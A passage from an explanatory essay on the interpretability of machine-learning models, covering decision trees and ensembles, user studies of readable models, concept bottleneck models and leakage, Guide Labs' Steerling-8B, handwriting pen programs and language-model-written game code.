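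Better learning algorithms cannot always prevent this. Izza and colleagues prove that, for some functions, even the smallest possible tree has paths with arbitrarily more conditions than necessary. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with at least one of ten warning signs. A tree can approve an applicant only after testing for all ten. If an applicant has only the last sign tested, the path to refusal has ten conditions, nine of them unnecessary.

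Izza and colleagues also found unnecessary conditions in trees from textbooks and research papers, and in nearly all the trees they produced with several learning tools. Removing the conditions took negligible time, so the problem is easy to fix as long as people know they need a program to read the tree for them.

### Rule lists and votes

The bank's policy on warning signs is awkward as a tree but takes only one line as a rule. Short rules are not necessarily easier to question, however. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) reports a "stark contrast" between decision trees and "their seemingly simpler cousins", decision lists and decision sets (rules without an order).

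Whether a model ever gives a particular output is easy to check in a decision tree but can be hard to check in a rule list. Suppose every rule in a long list predicts yes and only the last line predicts no. To find out whether a tree ever predicts no, one looks for an end point with that output. For the list, one has to find a person to whom none of the yes rules applies, and avoiding one rule may mean meeting the conditions of another. If each rule has three conditions, this is the same as satisfiability, an NP-complete problem. Single decisions are hard to check for the same reason, because confirming that certain facts guarantee a yes means showing that at least one yes rule applies to everyone with those facts.

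Combining models into an ensemble, where they vote on the output, also makes them harder to question. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) compared ensembles with single models in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*. All four questions in the table are as hard to answer for a random forest as for a neural network. Making each tree smaller does not change this, because the difficulty comes from the vote.

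Using fewer trees makes explanations easier to compute. An input reaches one end point in each tree, so a program can check every combination of end points. Three trees with 8 end points each have 512 combinations, while 100 such trees have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. For a fixed number of trees, the work grows only as a fixed power of their size. The exception is finding the smallest sufficient set, which is NP-complete even for one tree. Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are better than many shallow ones if people want a program to compute explanations.

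Even two linear models can be hard to question together. Suppose one approves applicants whose points add up to at least a target, the other approves those whose points add up to at most that target, and an applicant needs both approvals. Finding anyone who qualifies then means finding a set of facts whose points add up to exactly the target. With many facts and very large point values, this is another NP-complete problem. Yet both models are easy to read, and a clerk could apply them to an applicant in a minute.

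In terms of these complexity classes, a group of neural networks that vote is no harder to question than a single network, because the networks and their vote can be rewritten as one larger network.

### Whether readers catch a model's mistakes

None of these results involve people, who might do worse than a program on easy questions or do better by using their knowledge of the subject. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 participants estimated the prices of flats on the Upper West Side of New York, mostly with the help of a linear model.

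The first experiment split 1,250 participants into five groups. One group saw a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and their weights. Another saw a model with eight features and their weights. Two more groups had the same models with the weights hidden, and the fifth had no model. The two models made the same predictions for ordinary flats, so only the presentation differed. After ten practice flats, the participants with a model went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

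People who saw the model with two features and visible weights were the best at guessing its predictions, which is good evidence that they understood how it worked. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than people who saw the one with eight features and hidden weights, even though participants would have done better on average by copying the model.

The researchers used the last two flats to test whether participants would notice mistakes. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The final flat, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the bathrooms alone added more than $1 million. Participants who could see the weights corrected this prediction less than those who could not. The other flat was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. Participants who could see the weights estimated its price less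 accurately than those given a model with hidden weights, and those without any model did best.

This weakens one of Rudin's arguments for readable models, that readers can see what such a model ignores. People can overlook an omission even when it is visible, as with the two-feature model, which ignored the number of bedrooms although that number was on the same screen.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the extra detail of visible weights distracted people from the flat itself, and their other experiments offer some support. The second, with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, gave much the same results as the first, so New York's unusual prices did not explain them. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw a model, and those with visible weights then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants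 saw a note pointing out that a flat was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of visible weights essentially disappeared. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were also the worst at guessing the model's predictions.

The experiments show that making a model readable is not enough to make people notice its mistakes. But the participants were members of the public using an unfamiliar model, while the engineers who used a linear model to find faults in the New York manhole data knew their subject well. The experiments therefore don't rule out that readable models help experts.

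### Whether people can check a formal specification

Engineers sometimes define what a robot may do with a formal specification, a set of logical conditions that every plan must satisfy. In signal temporal logic, the conditions include times. For example, one formula requires a quantity *z* to stay below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic as interpretable by people. None had tested this claim on anyone other than their authors.

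Siu and colleagues asked 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, to check specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each participant judged 30 cases, each with starting positions and a specification for the blue team's plans. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some permitted plans would lose, or no plan could meet it. This is much like asking whether certain facts are sufficient for an output, since the specification has to guarantee a win whatever else the team does.

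On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would have given 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants were biased towards answering "valid". They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Suppose a specification requires blue to bring the flag home within 20 steps and to avoid the red player's square for the first 10. A reader can easily picture a safe route that does this, but has to look deliberately to find that the specification also permits a route that crosses the red player's square at step 11.

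Unfamiliar symbols cannot be the whole explanation. Scores did not differ significantly between cases that used a formula, indented English text or a decision tree, although people preferred the text. An earlier study that Siu and colleagues describe also suggests that knowing the notation is easier than understanding what a specification means. Students on a formal specification course correctly interpreted 89% of the symbols in another language, Z, but only 79% of the logical implications and 63% of the incomplete operations.

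The participants who knew formal methods tended to score somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. There were only 13 of them, so this is weak evidence about experts. The task was also new to everyone, and training in formal methods rarely includes practice at finding bad plans by hand. Siu and colleagues do not apply their figures directly to professional work, but real specifications are usually longer than those in the experiment, which had between 17 and 49 symbols. That is short for anything but the simplest robots.

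Siu and colleagues suggest showing people example plans along with the specification. A program could find the most useful example by searching for a plan that the specification permits but that loses. The search may be slow for a large system, but a reader can check one losing plan much more easily than a whole specification. Someone still has to define what counts as losing, which is much harder for a robot working among people than for a game of capture the flag.

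## Models with named concepts inside

The people who checked the capture-the-flag specifications knew what "flag" and "red player" referred to. In a larger model, working out what the words refer to can be the hardest part. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, John Wentworth (2022) argues that models built from logic, probability or causal diagrams look readable mainly because people have labeled their parts with words.

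### The words on a causal diagram

Wentworth's example is a small diagram of the kind found in the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Arrows run from the season to rain and to a lawn sprinkler, from both of these to wet pavement, and from wet pavement to slippery pavement. The diagram stands for a formula that splits the probability of any combination of the five facts into smaller pieces:

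*P*(all five) = *P*(season) × *P*(rain | season) × *P*(sprinkler | season) × *P*(wet | rain, sprinkler) × *P*(slippery | wet)

Suppose in spring it rains on half of all days, the sprinkler runs on a fifth of days regardless of rain, and either is enough to wet the pavement. The pavement stays dry on 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of days and is wet on 60%. Someone who sees wet pavement should put the probability of rain at 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 83%. If they then learn that the sprinkler was running, the wet pavement is no longer evidence of rain, and the probability falls back to 50%. A sensible person would reason the same way, so the model looks very readable.

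This arithmetic doesn't depend on the words in the diagram. Wentworth points out that the same diagram could be about sleep, with the season affecting room temperature and exercise, which affect sleep quality, which affects the next day's productivity. With the same numbers, if a person slept badly, there would be an 83% chance that the room was warm, and learning that the person had exercised too late would lower this to 50%. Replacing the words with random strings would not change the program's outputs, but nobody could tell what the program was about.

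Wentworth takes interpretability to mean connecting the parts of a model to things in the world. Researchers who find a neuron that responds reliably to trees have learned what the neuron stands for. A node labelled "tree" needs the same investigation, because the label does not show that the node tracks trees. Wentworth even suggests we are lucky that neural networks are winning, since nobody imagines that they understand an unlabelled neuron.

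Drew McDermott made an older form of this complaint in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), where he called such labels "wishful mnemonics". Envisioning's glossary entry *Wishful Mnemonics* gives UNDERSTAND, GOAL, BELIEVE and KNOW as typical examples. A researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the research was supposed to show. McDermott advised calling the loop something like G0034 and then trying to convince people that G0034 understands anything. The symbols in Cyc are open to the same objection, although each appears in many assertions that limit what it could mean.

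### Whether people can fix the meanings

Several readers replied to Wentworth that people fix the meanings when they build a diagram. The season can come from a calendar and the state of the sprinkler from a sensor on its valve. If the sensor breaks, the node will be wrong, but an engineer will know to check the sensor. A network trained to predict slippery pavement might learn to override the sensor whenever other inputs contradict it. This could make the network more accurate, but it would be harder to say what its internal value for the sprinkler represented.

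This reply works for small diagrams, where a sensor and its wiring, not the mathematics, connect a node to the world. It also shows why mistaken labels are less of a problem in such models, since people can find and correct them one at a time. Wentworth answered that large programs written by people have the same weakness as diagrams. Variables in these programs often stop matching what their names suggest, and many common bugs are mismatches of this kind.

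A fair comparison also needs two models that do the same job. To recognise trees in photographs, a diagram would need many nodes between the pixels and the answer. No one could write them all by hand, so an algorithm would have to create them, and they would be unlabelled, like the neurons in a neural network.

People in the discussion also disagreed about what "interpretable" means. One reader imagined a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels. The reader considered it interpretable but unreliable, because its builder can predict that it will fail in a deciduous forest in winter. The reply was that it is not interpretable as a tree detector, because anyone who trusts its name will make mistakes, even if they can read what it computes.

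Another reader accepted Wentworth's main point but found the post's title too strong, arguing that the difference between learned diagrams and networks is one of degree. A diagram that needs 5 unlabelled parameters for a task is easier to interpret than a network that needs 5,000, but people would understand neither a diagram with a trillion nor a network with a quadrillion. Diagrams do have the advantage that people know how conclusions are drawn from them, whereas researchers would have to discover the equivalent procedure inside a network. One reader guessed that if large models were 1,000 units of understanding away from being safe to use for critical decisions, turning a network into a fully labelled diagram would gain between one and five of those units.

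Wentworth is right that a name is no evidence of what a part of a model does, but the title overstates the argument. A name can be correct, and people can test whether it is.

### Concept bottleneck models

One way to run such a test is to make a network use named concepts and then check whether the names fit. In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed the concept bottleneck model, which has two parts. A neural network *g* looks at an input *x*, such as a photograph, and gives each named concept a score between 0 and 1. A simpler model *f* then decides from these scores alone, without access to the photograph:

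*y* = *f*(*g*(*x*))

Training requires right answers for the concepts as well as for the final decision. If both parts learn together, the algorithm minimises

loss on the decision + *λ* × loss on the concepts

where *λ* sets how much the concepts matter. The parts can also learn separately. In that case *g* learns to predict the concepts, while *f* learns to decide from the correct concepts that people have supplied.

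Koh and colleagues tried this on photographs of 200 species of birds, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as the colour of the wings and the shape of the beak. A person can correct a concept and let *f* decide again. Suppose a photograph shows an American goldfinch, which is yellow with black wings, and *g* gives "yellow breast" 0.9 and "black wings" only 0.2 because the wings are in shadow. Suppose also that *f* uses these sums:

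- Goldfinch: 2 × yellow breast + 3 × black wings = 1.8 + 0.6 = 2.4
- Yellow warbler: 2 × yellow breast + 1 = 2.8

The model classifies the bird as a yellow warbler. A birdwatcher who notices the black wings can set the black-wings score to 1, which raises the goldfinch's total to 4.8 and changes the answer to goldfinch. An ordinary network has no single number that stands for black wings, so nobody could correct it this way.

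In the bird experiments, the concept bottleneck model misidentified about 20% of the test photographs when its parts were trained together, compared with 17–18% for an ordinary network. The loss of accuracy is modest, but it depends on the list of concepts. If two species differ only in their song or in an attribute not on the list, *f* should be unable to tell them apart.

### Information hidden in the decimals

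Sometimes *f* can tell them apart anyway, because the scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. Researchers call this leakage. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, but a score with two decimals can take about 100 values, enough for nearly 7 bits.

A model with only the concept "black wings" might have to distinguish goldfinches from scarlet tanagers. The males of both species have black wings, so the correct score is 1 for every photograph, and a model that gave correct scores could only guess. But *g* can give the goldfinches 0.98 and the tanagers 0.92, and *f* can learn to answer "tanager" whenever the score is below 0.95, so the model identifies every bird correctly.

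Training encourages this. With the usual loss for yes-or-no concepts, −ln(score) when the right answer is yes, scores of 0.98 and 0.92 give losses of 0.02 and 0.08, or 0.05 on average. Guessing between two equally common species gives a loss of ln 2 = 0.69. The hidden signal therefore lowers the total loss unless *λ* is above about 13.

If a model uses the score "black wings: 0.92" to encode "tanager", someone who sees that score will probably think the model is slightly unsure about the wings. Corrections also stop working. If a birdwatcher sees that the wings are certainly black and sets the score to 1, the model will call the tanager a goldfinch. The model does calculate its answer from the "black wings" score, but the explanation "it decided from the wings" is false because that score doesn't describe the bird's wings.

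Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that this happens in trained models, even when *g* is trained on the concepts first, without the final task. In their experiment with handwritten digits, the only concepts were whether a digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. For every other digit, the correct answer to both was no, yet the scores still helped a second model tell odd digits from even ones. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, for example, so the exact scores reflect the digit's shape.

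In the same year, Margeloiu and colleagues tested whether bird models base their concepts on the right parts of the image. In their saliency maps, the regions highlighted for a concept often had little to do with the part of the bird it named. Saliency maps are unreliable, as Rudin's husky and flute show, so this is weaker evidence than the digits. But it suggests that a concept's name can also be wrong because the network relies on a correlated feature. If nearly all the yellow-breasted birds in a collection also have black wings, a network can score well on "black wings" by detecting the yellow breast.

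The simplest remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1, which would leave the model unable to tell goldfinches from tanagers. Rounding also removes legitimate uncertainty, for example about wings hidden by a branch. Another remedy is to train the parts separately. *f* then learns only from correct concepts, so it cannot learn what a score of 0.92 means. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, separate training raised the error on the birds from about 20% to 24%. Some of the jointly trained model's accuracy may therefore have come from leakage, although separate training also has the disadvantage that *f* never learns to handle *g*'s mistakes.

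Another approach is to add unnamed concepts, where the network can put information that the named ones do not cover. This removes much of the reason for leakage but leaves part of each decision unexplained.

### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

Guide Labs has applied this last approach to a language model. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described the method. The company released the model's weights with *Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026) and later published a long technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Guide Labs, 2026).

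Steerling-8B has about 33,000 named concepts, such as "Risk and Danger", and about 100,000 that it discovered during training. Like other language models, it turns the text so far into a list of numbers, or vector, *h*, from which a final layer calculates a score for every possible next piece of text. (Steerling fills in blanks in a block of text instead of always predicting the next piece, but this matters little here.) Each concept has a vector of its own, and the model splits *h* into three parts:

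*h* = named + discovered + remainder

The named part is the sum of the named concepts' vectors, each multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that measures how active the concept is. The discovered part works the same way. The remainder is the rest of *h*. In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 discovered concepts can be active at once.

The final layer only multiplies and adds, so each concept's contribution to the score of a word is

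activity of the concept × match between the concept's vector and the word

If the concept "Risk and Danger" has an activity of 0.5 and its match with the word "lose" is 2, it adds 1 to the score of "lose". In an example from Guide Labs, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets" contributed most to part of the answer. "Small Number Representations" and "Second-Person Address" were also among the top five, perhaps because the answer is a numbered list that addresses the reader as "you".

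Nobody could label a trillion pieces of text by hand, so Guide Labs built a separate system, Atlas, to do it. Atlas collected hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents and merged them into the list of concepts. A smaller neural network then labelled about 11 billion short passages. What the names mean therefore depends largely on Atlas. To check the names, Guide Labs showed people the words typical of a concept's passages and asked them to rate how well different names fitted, from 1 to 5. Names from Atlas scored 3.98 on average, names written by other people 3.50, and the names of similar concepts 2.72. The study was a pilot, but it suggests that most of the names describe their passages sensibly.

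Whether Steerling uses the names as Atlas does is a separate matter. The labels record only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage. During training, the model gives each piece of text a probability *p* for the concept, and the algorithm compares the label with the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)…

With probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, this is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.6. The order of the probabilities doesn't affect the result, so in "Alice likes ice cream", this part of the training loss is the same whether the model finds the concept "dessert" in "Alice" or in "ice cream".

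Guide Labs reports that Steerling scores 96.2% at detecting named concepts in text it had not trained on. This is the probability that it rates a passage with the concept higher than one without it. The validation labels described in the technical report also come from Atlas, so results of this kind show that Steerling has learned how Atlas uses a name, but not that Atlas uses it as people would.

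Adding named concepts seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. Ismail and colleagues trained pairs of smaller models on the same data, one with the concepts and one without, and the two versions scored almost the same on five standard tests. Guide Labs compares Steerling itself with other developers' models. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven tests, ahead of LLaMA 2 7B at 48.2% and behind LLaMA 3 8B at 60.0%, both of which had more training. This comparison is weaker evidence of how the concepts affect accuracy, because the models also differ in their data and design.

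### How much of a prediction the names carry

Guide Labs measures how much of each word's score comes from concepts instead of the remainder. The figure was "over 84%" when the company released the model, and the technical report gives 87.6% for the version with all its training. Both figures combine the named and the discovered concepts:

share = (|named| + |discovered|) ÷ (|named| + |discovered| + |remainder|)

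If the named concepts add 6 points to a word's score, the discovered ones 1 and the remainder 1, the named and discovered concepts together account for 7/8 of the score, or 87.5%. That share is the same if the named concepts add 1 point and the discovered ones 6, so the headline figure can be high whether the named concepts contribute most of a prediction or very little.

The discovered concepts have no names until someone studies them. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes some that are easy to recognise, including one for British spelling, one for typing errors and one for the word "you" in six languages. People had to work out these meanings after training, as researchers do with ordinary networks. Steerling has about three times as many discovered concepts as named ones.

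In the design that Ismail and colleagues described in 2025, predictions depended only on the concepts. By June 2026, Guide Labs had compared models with and without a remainder, and it kept the remainder because leaving it out reduced the model's ability too much. In the finished model, removing the remainder has only a small effect on several tests, according to the company, so the concepts still carry much of the useful information.

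Guide Labs stresses that the three parts add up exactly to the model's score. This is true by definition, because the remainder is whatever the concepts leave over, so it is no evidence that the names are right. Shuffling all 33,000 names would leave the sums just as exact, as with the random strings on Wentworth's diagram. The detection test is better evidence because shuffled names would fail it.

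The sums also cover only the last step of the calculation. Guide Labs says the concept module contains 4% of the model's parameters. The rest of the network determines which concepts are active, and the concept names do not explain how. If the model activates "Risk and Danger" for a bad reason, the list of contributions will show that the concept was active but not why. Guide Labs acknowledges this and does not claim that people can understand the entire model.

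### Leakage in Steerling

A concept's activity in Steerling is a continuous number, so leakage is possible. The technical report gives the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The sums would still give the concept's effect correctly, but its name would not fully describe it.

To prevent this, Guide Labs replaced the model's own named concepts with the labels from Atlas while the model was learning to predict words. This resembles the separate training of the bird models. Guide Labs made the replacements every time at first and later half the time, then reduced them to zero in the last stage of training because a user's conversation comes without labels. From then on, the pressure to predict words could again push extra information into the named concepts.

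Another part of the training penalises overlap between the named and the discovered concepts. The overlap rose sharply during the final third of the main training run, which Guide Labs attributes partly to the model's growing reliance on its own concepts instead of the labels. A revised penalty later reduced the overlap by 19%. But the penalty detects only linear relationships, and concepts can also be related nonlinearly. It also does not test whether the "sports" concept carries information about anything besides sports. A direct test would check whether, in passages correctly labelled "sports", the concept's exact activity predicts something unrelated, such as the gender of the people mentioned.

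A forum post about *Steerling-8B* raises the more general objection that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if the concepts did not cause its outputs. This does not quite apply to the last step, where the concepts' contributions are part of each score. But the names could still be misleading, since a concept may affect the output for reasons that have little to do with its name.

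### Changing a concept to see what happens

A stronger test of a concept's name is to activate the concept and see whether the text changes to match the name. Guide Labs did this for 72 randomly chosen concepts by adding each concept's vector inside the network while the model wrote. Another language model gave the text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how clearly the concept appeared and one for how well written the text was. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either score is low.

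| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Name and description in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Vector added, before the last stage of training | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Vector added, after the last stage | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Adding the vectors made the concepts appear far more often than by chance. Many of the names therefore describe what their concepts do. But before the last stage of training, roughly a third of the concepts stayed inactive no matter how strongly Guide Labs added their vectors. The company traced this to the absence of added vectors in earlier training, so it included some in the last stage and rewarded the model for activating the right concept and for using words typical of it.

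The later scores partly result from that practice, so they are better evidence that people can control the model through the names than that the names describe how it works when no one intervenes. Even the advantage for control is unclear, because putting a concept's name and description in the prompt, which users can do with any language model, gave a slightly higher combined score. However, Guide Labs measured that score on the earlier version of the model.

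## Generative models written as programs

In Steerling, names cover only the last step of the calculation. Some researchers want the earlier steps to be readable too, so they write the whole model as a program that describes how the data were produced. Such a model is generative, meaning it can produce new examples as well as evaluate existing ones.

Wentworth's diagram of the wet pavement is a small generative model. A program can use it to simulate a day by picking a season, choosing at random whether it rains and whether the sprinkler runs, and determining whether the pavement gets wet. The same steps explain why the pavement is wet on a real day, so nobody needs a second model to explain the first.

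But a generative model is only as readable as its steps. A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, starts with random noise and removes a little at a time until a picture appears. A language model writes text piece by piece. Anyone can look at the half-finished picture or text, but a neural network with up to billions of parameters calculates each step. The steps also have little to do with how the data came about, since photographs are not made by gradually removing noise.

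### A program that draws characters

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, treated handwritten characters as programs for moving a pen. They had people copy 1,623 characters on a web page and recorded every movement. The characters came from 50 alphabets, including Hebrew, Korean and some invented for television.

A stroke lasts from putting the pen down to lifting it, and brief pauses divide it into simpler movements. To invent a character, the model makes three kinds of random choice:

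1. It chooses the number of strokes, based on how often each number occurs in real alphabets.
2. It builds each stroke from a library of 1,250 pen movements. The probability of each movement depends on the one before it.
3. It chooses where each later stroke begins. This can be a place unrelated to the earlier strokes (34% of the time), the start of an earlier stroke (5%), its end (11%) or somewhere along it (50%).

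Together, these choices make up a program for one character. For a capital T, the program might draw a line from left to right, then start a second stroke halfway along the first and draw straight down. Each run gives a slightly different T, because the model adds small random changes to the strokes before it puts ink on the page. The probability of the whole process is

*P*(character) × *P*(drawing | character) × *P*(image | drawing)

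### Finding the program behind an image

To recognise a character, the model has to work backwards from an image to a program that could have produced it. A T could also come from three strokes: the left half of the bar, the right half starting where the left half ends, and a downstroke from the same point. Both programs produce the same image, so the choice between them depends on their prior probabilities. If we count only the types of relation between strokes, the two-stroke program has a probability of 0.50 and the three-stroke program has 0.11 × 0.11 = 0.012. The two-stroke program is about 41 times as probable, and the extra movement in the three-stroke program widens the gap.

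Trying every possible program would take far too long. The search that Lake and colleagues describe in their supplement first thins the ink to lines one pixel wide and marks where they end or fork. It then traces the lines in many random ways, as a pen might have drawn them, and adjusts the most promising results to fit the image. This produces a short list of scored programs. For one image in the paper, the best program had a log-probability of −505 and the next best −593, so the first is far more probable.

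To decide whether another image shows the same character, the model adjusts the programs on its list to fit the new image and calculates how probable they make that image. In the paper's example, the score was −646 for the same character and lower for two others, at −1,276 and −1,794. Anyone who doubts the answer can look at the strokes the model found.

### How people and neural networks compared

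In the main test, people and models saw a single image of an unfamiliar character and had to find the same character among 20 from its alphabet, drawn by someone else. Lake and colleagues report these error rates:

| Method | Errors |
| --- | --- |
| Pen programs | 3.3% |
| People | 4.5% |
| Neural network designed for comparing pairs of images | 8.0% |
| Standard image-recognition network | 13.5% |
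| Network combined with a hierarchy of categories | 34.8% |
| Direct comparison of the shapes in the images | 38.8% |
| Guessing | 95% |

The pen programs also needed less prior training. The model and the networks had first learned from 30 other alphabets. When the researchers cut these to five, the model's error rate rose only to about 4%, while the standard network's rose to between 22% and 24%. Building characters from parts also lowered the model's error rate, which was 14.0% in a version that could use only one stroke per character.

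The researchers also showed judges nine new versions of a character drawn by people and nine drawn by the model, and asked which set the model had drawn. The judges were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance. They were right 59% of the time when they watched the characters being drawn, so the model's stroke order and direction were close to people's but not the same.

For this subject, at least, the model with readable steps was also the most accurate. But the comparison is with networks from 2015, and it favoured the pen-program model because that model learned from recorded pen movements, while the paper mentions only images as training material for the networks.

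### What the researchers supplied

The model learned its library of movements by grouping about 55,000 recorded ones. It also learned how many strokes characters have, which movements tend to follow one another, where strokes usually begin and how much they vary. People supplied nearly everything else. They decided that characters consist of strokes, that pauses divide strokes into parts and that strokes can relate in four ways. They also specified how ink spreads on the page. Lake and colleagues call this causal structure "prewired" and suggest that a future model might learn it.

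Even the learned part is too big to read in full, because the table of which movement follows which has 1,250 × 1,250 entries, or nearly 1.6 million. But each entry has a clear meaning, and a person can look up the few that matter for one character. The movements have numbers instead of names, but anyone can see what movement 17 is by drawing it.

The search is harder to follow. If the model misreads a character, the right program may have been improbable, or the random tracing may never have produced it. A reader can't tell which from the winning program and would have to study the search code and the rejected candidates.

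The model also leaves out knowledge that people use when they read. According to Lake and colleagues, it does not explicitly represent symmetry, parallel lines, or optional parts, such as the bar that some people put through a 7. They think programs could capture these too, but only with more abstract and complex structure.

### Whether readable programs could cover the whole world

Two readers argued about this in the discussion under *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. One of them, who works on probabilistic programming, said a program may be readable because its parts have helpful names or because its structure makes sense whatever the names are. The researcher argued that learned programs usually have a sensible structure because people design the space of programs the algorithm chooses from. Two examples were the pen programs and a 2019 method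 by Saad and colleagues for data that change over time, which builds formulas from parts such as a trend or a repeating cycle. A reader can tell from the formula whether the data are likely to be periodic.

The other reader accepted this for handwriting but doubted that it would hold for more general programs. A program with general human-level ability would need to model everything, from the usual colour of tyres to when white clothes are considered gauche and which inequality to try in a certain type of maths problem, and might be a billion times more complicated than the one for handwritten characters. The reader also doubted that anyone could automatically find English names for whatever goes on when a great physicist thinks about mathematics.

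The researcher answered with examples of large existing programs. The game engine Unity models physical objects, Pixar's RenderMan models light and images, and GLEAMviz models the global spread of epidemics. All three are useful and more readable than a neural network, even if no single person understands the whole program. The researcher admitted that people wrote these programs, and that methods for learning programs automatically were at an early stage. The other reader replied that a program could be easier to read than a network and still too hard to read.

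The examples show that a program can be very long and still well organised. But a game engine contains general rules and few particular facts. Unity can simulate how a tyre rolls, but the game's developer has to specify that the tyre is black. A program that predicts what a street looks like needs many such facts. Writing them into the code, whether by hand or with an algorithm, makes the code enormous. If the program learns them from data instead, people may again be able to read only the learning procedure, as with GPT-3.

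The researcher's argument also depends on people choosing the space of programs. In a narrow space, whatever the algorithm finds will look familiar. Every pen program, for example, consists of strokes. Covering more subjects requires a wider space, where more of the programs are unreadable. Python, for example, can express the pen programs and also any neural network.

### World models in Python

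Researchers have since used language models to write Python programs that serve as world models, meaning they predict how a game or other environment responds to an action. In WorldCoder, which the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes, a language model writes code for the state of the environment, the effect of each action and the rewards, and corrects the code as new experience comes in. The resulting simulation runs without the language model, whereas other systems use a language model to predict the result of every action.

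*PoE-World* (2025) tackles Atari games, where many objects move at once. Instead of one long program, it uses many short ones, each of which gives probabilities for some aspect of what happens next, and multiplies their probabilities together. Suppose a character touches a key. One program gives an 80% chance that the key stays where it is, because objects usually do. Another gives a 90% chance that it disappears, because the character has picked it up. The products are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for staying and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for disappearing, so the combined model gives a 0.18 ÷ 0.26 = 69% chance that the key disappears. (The real method also learns a weight for each program.)

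Each short program is easy to read, but a person who reads only the first will expect the key to stay. Programmers had a more severe form of this problem with XCON's rules. Here, each program's influence is an explicit number, but the prediction still depends on all the programs that apply.

The researchers tested PoE-World on Pong and on Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must collect a key before scoring any points. A short demonstration of that game never reached the key. PoE-World combined with a planner was the only method in the comparison, which included WorldCoder, to score, both in the original game and in a version with the objects rearranged. But on one test of predicting the next moment of a game, PoE-World's accuracy was only 31%, compared with 10% for WorldCoder.

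### Google DeepMind's game programs

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) used Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to write programs for ten board and card games, four of which they had invented. Given the rules in English and records of five games, Gemini wrote Python functions to list the legal moves, apply a move, determine what each player can see, and award points. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar functions, such as "get_legal_actions".

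An automatic test compared the program's output with every step of the recorded games. Whenever a test failed, Gemini received the error message and tried again, for up to about 500 attempts. Before each move, a standard search algorithm used the finished program to simulate 1,000 possible continuations and picked the move that led to the best results.

In the five games without hidden information, including backgammon and a variant of chess, the programs reproduced the rules correctly. They were about as useful to the search as the real game code, and the combination beat Gemini playing on its own. Games with hidden cards or values were harder, because the player also needs code that guesses what is hidden. Tests on new games gave these results:

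| Game | Steps predicted correctly | Guesses that fit what the player saw | Calls to Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quadranto (invented) | 100% | 98.6% | 6 |
| Leduc poker | 99.8% | 100% | 4.4 |
| Bargaining | 98.3% | 100% | 23 |
| Hand of war (invented) | 98.1% | 93.6% | 144 |
| Gin rummy | 74.6% | 53.8% | 500 |

The programs matched or beat Gemini in all of these games except Hand of war. Gin rummy was the clearest failure, although the paper's text gives a slightly better figure of 79% for its steps. Lehrach and colleagues blame the game's complicated, multi-stage scoring. They also warn that the good result against Gemini in gin rummy mostly reflects Gemini's poor play. Much stronger language models have appeared since and may not have the same difficulty.

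A harder version of the experiment never showed Gemini the hidden cards, even after a game ended, so the tests could check only whether the program reproduced what the player saw. In gin rummy, the share of guesses that fit during training fell sharply, to about 6%, but the programs still matched or beat Gemini in play. A program that passes such tests may not represent the hidden cards as the game does, so a reader can't assume that a variable called "opponent_hand" holds the opponent's actual cards. Similarly, a concept in a bottleneck model may not be what its name suggests.

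### What people can read in these programs

People can understand the code Gemini wrote without understanding Gemini. A finished game program runs without a language model, so its code is a complete and faithful account of what the program does. Steerling, by contrast, uses an unreadable network for every prediction. The code leaves out the reasons for writing it that way, as MYCIN's rules left out the reasons for following them, though a game's rulebook usually supplies the reasons for the code.

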